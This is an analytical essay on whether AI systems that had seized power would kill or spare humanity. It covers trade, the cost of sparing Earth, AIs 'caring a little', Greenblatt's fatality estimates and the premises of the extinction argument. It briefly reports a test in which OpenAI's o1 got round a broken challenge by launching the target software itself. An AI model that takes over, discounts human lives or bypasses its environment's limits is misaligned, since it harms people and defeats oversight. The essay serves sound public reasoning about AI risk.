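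A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, people will keep a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would make more sense to use the resources that sustain them to run more AIs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* adds that people can adapt only so far, that they use valuable inputs less efficiently, and that deals with them have transaction costs. It concludes that we would have to find non-economic reasons for our existence. People who owned land or shares might live well on the income, but only while AIs respected their property. *On comparative advantage and AGI* discusses how everyone else would get by.

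Grace (2023) thinks humans don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, a reason she says is missed when people cite ants to argue that an AI wouldn't trade with us. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase off other insects and carry glue into cracks. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, and she guesses that for $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be a good deal for both sides if we could communicate it.

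Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, an obstacle that wouldn't exist between AIs and us. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would immediately find us useless. But she concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything we can. Communication doesn't ensure fair terms either. People can make themselves understood to dogs, but they breed dogs to suit their own purposes rather than bargain with them.

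In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, for example, a human and an AI working together now play worse than the AI alone. Soares adds that an AI could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner. This would take far more advanced technology than seizing a factory, so trade might protect people for some time, but probably not permanently.

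### The price of sparing Earth

Another common reply is that space is so big that superintelligences would have no need of the Earth. Sunlight gives a measure of what leaving us alone would cost. The Earth blocks a disc of light, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance between them, so the fraction that reaches us is:

fraction = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of the sphere's power.

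Yudkowsky answers that an AI could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources and still not do it. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He could easily spend it on something he wanted, and in Yudkowsky's view the outcome for humans depends almost entirely on what the AI wants. If an AI did want people to live, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food would take much more, but still only part of that sunlight.

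Yudkowsky offers the analogy only to refute the argument from size, which it does. It doesn't show that an AI would be unwilling to spend $77 on anything.

Yudkowsky's case also needs some AI to want nearly all the sunlight, though an AI might be content with a few gigawatts. He thinks companies would replace an unambitious AI with one that earned more. He also cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured system, started a new copy of the software itself, and had it print out the answer. Yudkowsky infers that training on hard problems produces AIs that go to great lengths. That seems right, but an AI can go to great lengths to finish a task without having a goal that nothing could ever satisfy. His better argument is that an AI with a hundred wants would probably have at least one that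 it could always further with a little more energy. If there are many AIs, only one has to be like this, provided the others don't restrain it.

### Caring a little

Christiano thought Soares had ignored the most important question. He estimated that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, so even a tiny preference either way would decide whether we survive. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they barely care about, and on honouring gods that many of them doubt exist. Minds seem to acquire preferences in a messy way, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology to justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it.

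He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AIs, because a few days' delay can lose a war, even though it hardly matters to a society as a whole. Weak AIs might also kill people to carry out threats, and some AIs might have other preferences that were bad for us, such as impatience or dislike. He thought an AI might also kill us for resources out of pure indifference, but that this was less likely than any of the other causes.

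Soares replied that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to improve on us, just as people who cared about nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, makes the same argument. An AI could have some humanlike values without having all of ours at a low weight, and people would flourish only if that were part of the outcome it liked best.

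Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is persuasive about an AI that ranks possible worlds and builds the one it likes best. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might instead respect the boundaries of creatures that already exist. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on the ones it found. Most people similarly feel they shouldn't throw their neighbours out, even if they can imagine a better use for the house. We don't know whether AIs would acquire this attitude or keep it as they redesigned themselves, but it is a much less demanding requirement than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

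### Estimates of the deaths

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate deaths in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so they aren't estimates of the overall danger. Given such a takeover, he expects about half of living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 per cent. If a takeover had a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of extinction by that route would be about 5 per cent.

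He considers three causes of death:

- Industrial expansion. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it kills a high proportion of people and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.
- AIs that want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing mass death, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.
- The takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way. If industry hasn't caused extinction, he expects this to kill about a quarter of people, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

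Greenblatt's figure for industry depends on whether AIs care at least slightly about keeping people alive. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that they do and a 20 per cent chance that such a small motive isn't enough, so it would save us in about 70 per cent of cases. He then adjusts for the possibility that AIs care much more.

An AI with only a small motive to spare people might not do so if it was in a hurry. Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would probably delay expansion by less than a month. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years, so an AI willing to wait to use its resources would lose almost nothing. But if competing AIs were doubling their industry every month, one that waited a month for our sake would end up half the size of the others. Natural selection could matter most to human survival in this case, because competition can turn a negligible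 sacrifice into one too large to keep making. Greenblatt also allows that an AI might intend to spare us but never act on it, as large organisations often neglect tiny priorities.

AIs might keep humans alive partly because they expect to meet aliens who would reward them for it, or because of reasoning about deals with parties they could never meet. One reader of the post thought AIs had only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of caring even a little, nearly all of it because of aliens. If that figure replaced Greenblatt's 85 per cent, the chance that a small motive saves humans would fall from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely AIs are to care a little, which nobody knows how to measure.

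Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of the post, objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans needn't give them a small share of its resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which is a lot to give up for one planet. An AI that valued a human life as much as a thousandth of a star would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it wouldn't give up a galaxy.

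Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up the billionth. He thought this natural, because even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The objection shows that his 85 per cent estimate depends on more than a faint liking for people. The AI must have either a concern for them that grows with its wealth or a rule against killing that it doesn't trade off against stars. People often have such concerns, but it is disputed whether AIs would.

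### Survival without a say

An AI that kept people alive might not give them good lives. Cattle are among the most numerous large animals on Earth because people want them, but few people would want to live as cattle do. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could take closer to a trillionth of its resources than a billionth. He counts the scan as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. Soares thinks most of the exotic outcomes in which people survive an indifferent AI involve something he would still call dying.

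People might also live comfortably with no power over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers an AI that keeps humanity going but controls nearly everything else. It argues that people could still make their own decisions in such a world, just as they do now within limits set by the laws of physics. This might be a good life by most people's standards. But people would depend on the AI's continued goodwill. Its goals, unlike the laws of physics, could drift, and people would have no way to object if they did.

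How much this matters depends on what one wants to protect. Soares says he cares mostly about making the future of the universe wonderful, so he spends little time on whether people might keep a spare asteroid. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that it would be misleading to tell them they almost certainly will be if there is a real possibility that they would be left a small, safe place to live. The commenter is right that a forecast that everyone will be killed differs from a forecast that everyone will survive but lose any say in the future, though the second outcome could still be a catastrophe.

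### The weak claim and the strong one

The weak claim, that hyper-intelligent software would not necessarily support human survival, holds up because Soares has described a coherent case in which it wouldn't. In that case, the AI is self-sufficient, has no concern for people, and has a use for everything they live on. The possibility of trading with humans and the few resources needed to spare them affect how likely this case is, but they don't make it incoherent.

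The strong claim is that superintelligence would cause human extinction. It needs several more premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own.
2. Those goals give people no protection, either as something the AI values or as a limit on what it will do.
3. The AI becomes powerful enough to override people, and neither people nor other AIs stop it.
4. It can do without human labour altogether.
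5. Its plans destroy the conditions people need, or it decides that people are worth removing.
6. Nobody else with power pays or forces it to keep some people alive.
7. The deaths include everyone, even people in shelters and remote places.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues at length that the AI would be powerful and have destructive wants, but hardly argues for the premise about long-term goals. If that premise is false, someone could build a superintelligence that only answered questions honestly. A review in Lawfare judges the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give AIs the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

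The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel grants in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence would bring a significant chance of human extinction, but not that extinction would be nearly certain. He thinks designers might make it humble and cautious, which would affect its goals. He also thinks a superintelligence might be a worthy descendant that carries on much of what is worth preserving in humanity. That is a reason to mind extinction less in some cases, but it doesn't make the people now alive any less likely to die.

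To be 95 per cent sure of all seven premises, you would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each, given those before it. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each, on the same basis, would put the chance of extinction at about 21 per cent. The premises do support one another, since an AI able to override everyone could probably learn to run its own power stations. It is much harder to be 99 per cent sure that the AI's goals would give people no protection, because this concerns the motives of a kind of mind that nobody has yet built.
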